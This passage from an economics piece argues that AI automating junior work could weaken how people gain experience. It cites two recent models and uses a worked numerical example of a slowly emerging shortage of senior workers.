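Graduates who take non-graduate jobs may lower average pay for both graduates and non-graduates, which can hide the damage by leaving the graduate wage premium almost unchanged. The premium had already been flat since 2015, so a few more years of stability would be weak evidence of how new graduates are faring.

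### Where experienced workers come from

If AI lowers demand for juniors and raises it for seniors, firms may eventually run short of seniors, because people gain experience by doing junior work. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe two recent models of this problem. In Enrique Ide's 2026 model, novices learn by doing entry-level work alongside experts. Automating that work raises experts' income relative to novices' but can slow the transfer of knowledge to the next generation. In Cai's *The AI skill trap* (2026), workers who use AI produce more at first but can learn more slowly because they practice less.

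Such a shortage could take years to appear. Suppose a profession hires 100 juniors a year, half of whom become seniors after eight years and then work for another 24. It would then have 1,200 seniors. If it cuts hiring to 81 juniors a year, the number of seniors doesn't change for eight years. It then falls by about 10 a year, and is 8 percent lower after another decade. If the remaining juniors also learn less because AI does their practice work, fewer than half may be ready for promotion.

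A single firm has little reason to prevent a shortage of experienced workers. The firm pays for juniors' training, but competitors can hire them once they are experienced, so each firm may prefer to let others do the training. Firms may also expect AI to do senior work by the time the shortage arrives. If it can't, experienced workers' pay would keep rising because few people had the chance to learn their skills, even if AI no longer increased demand for those skills.
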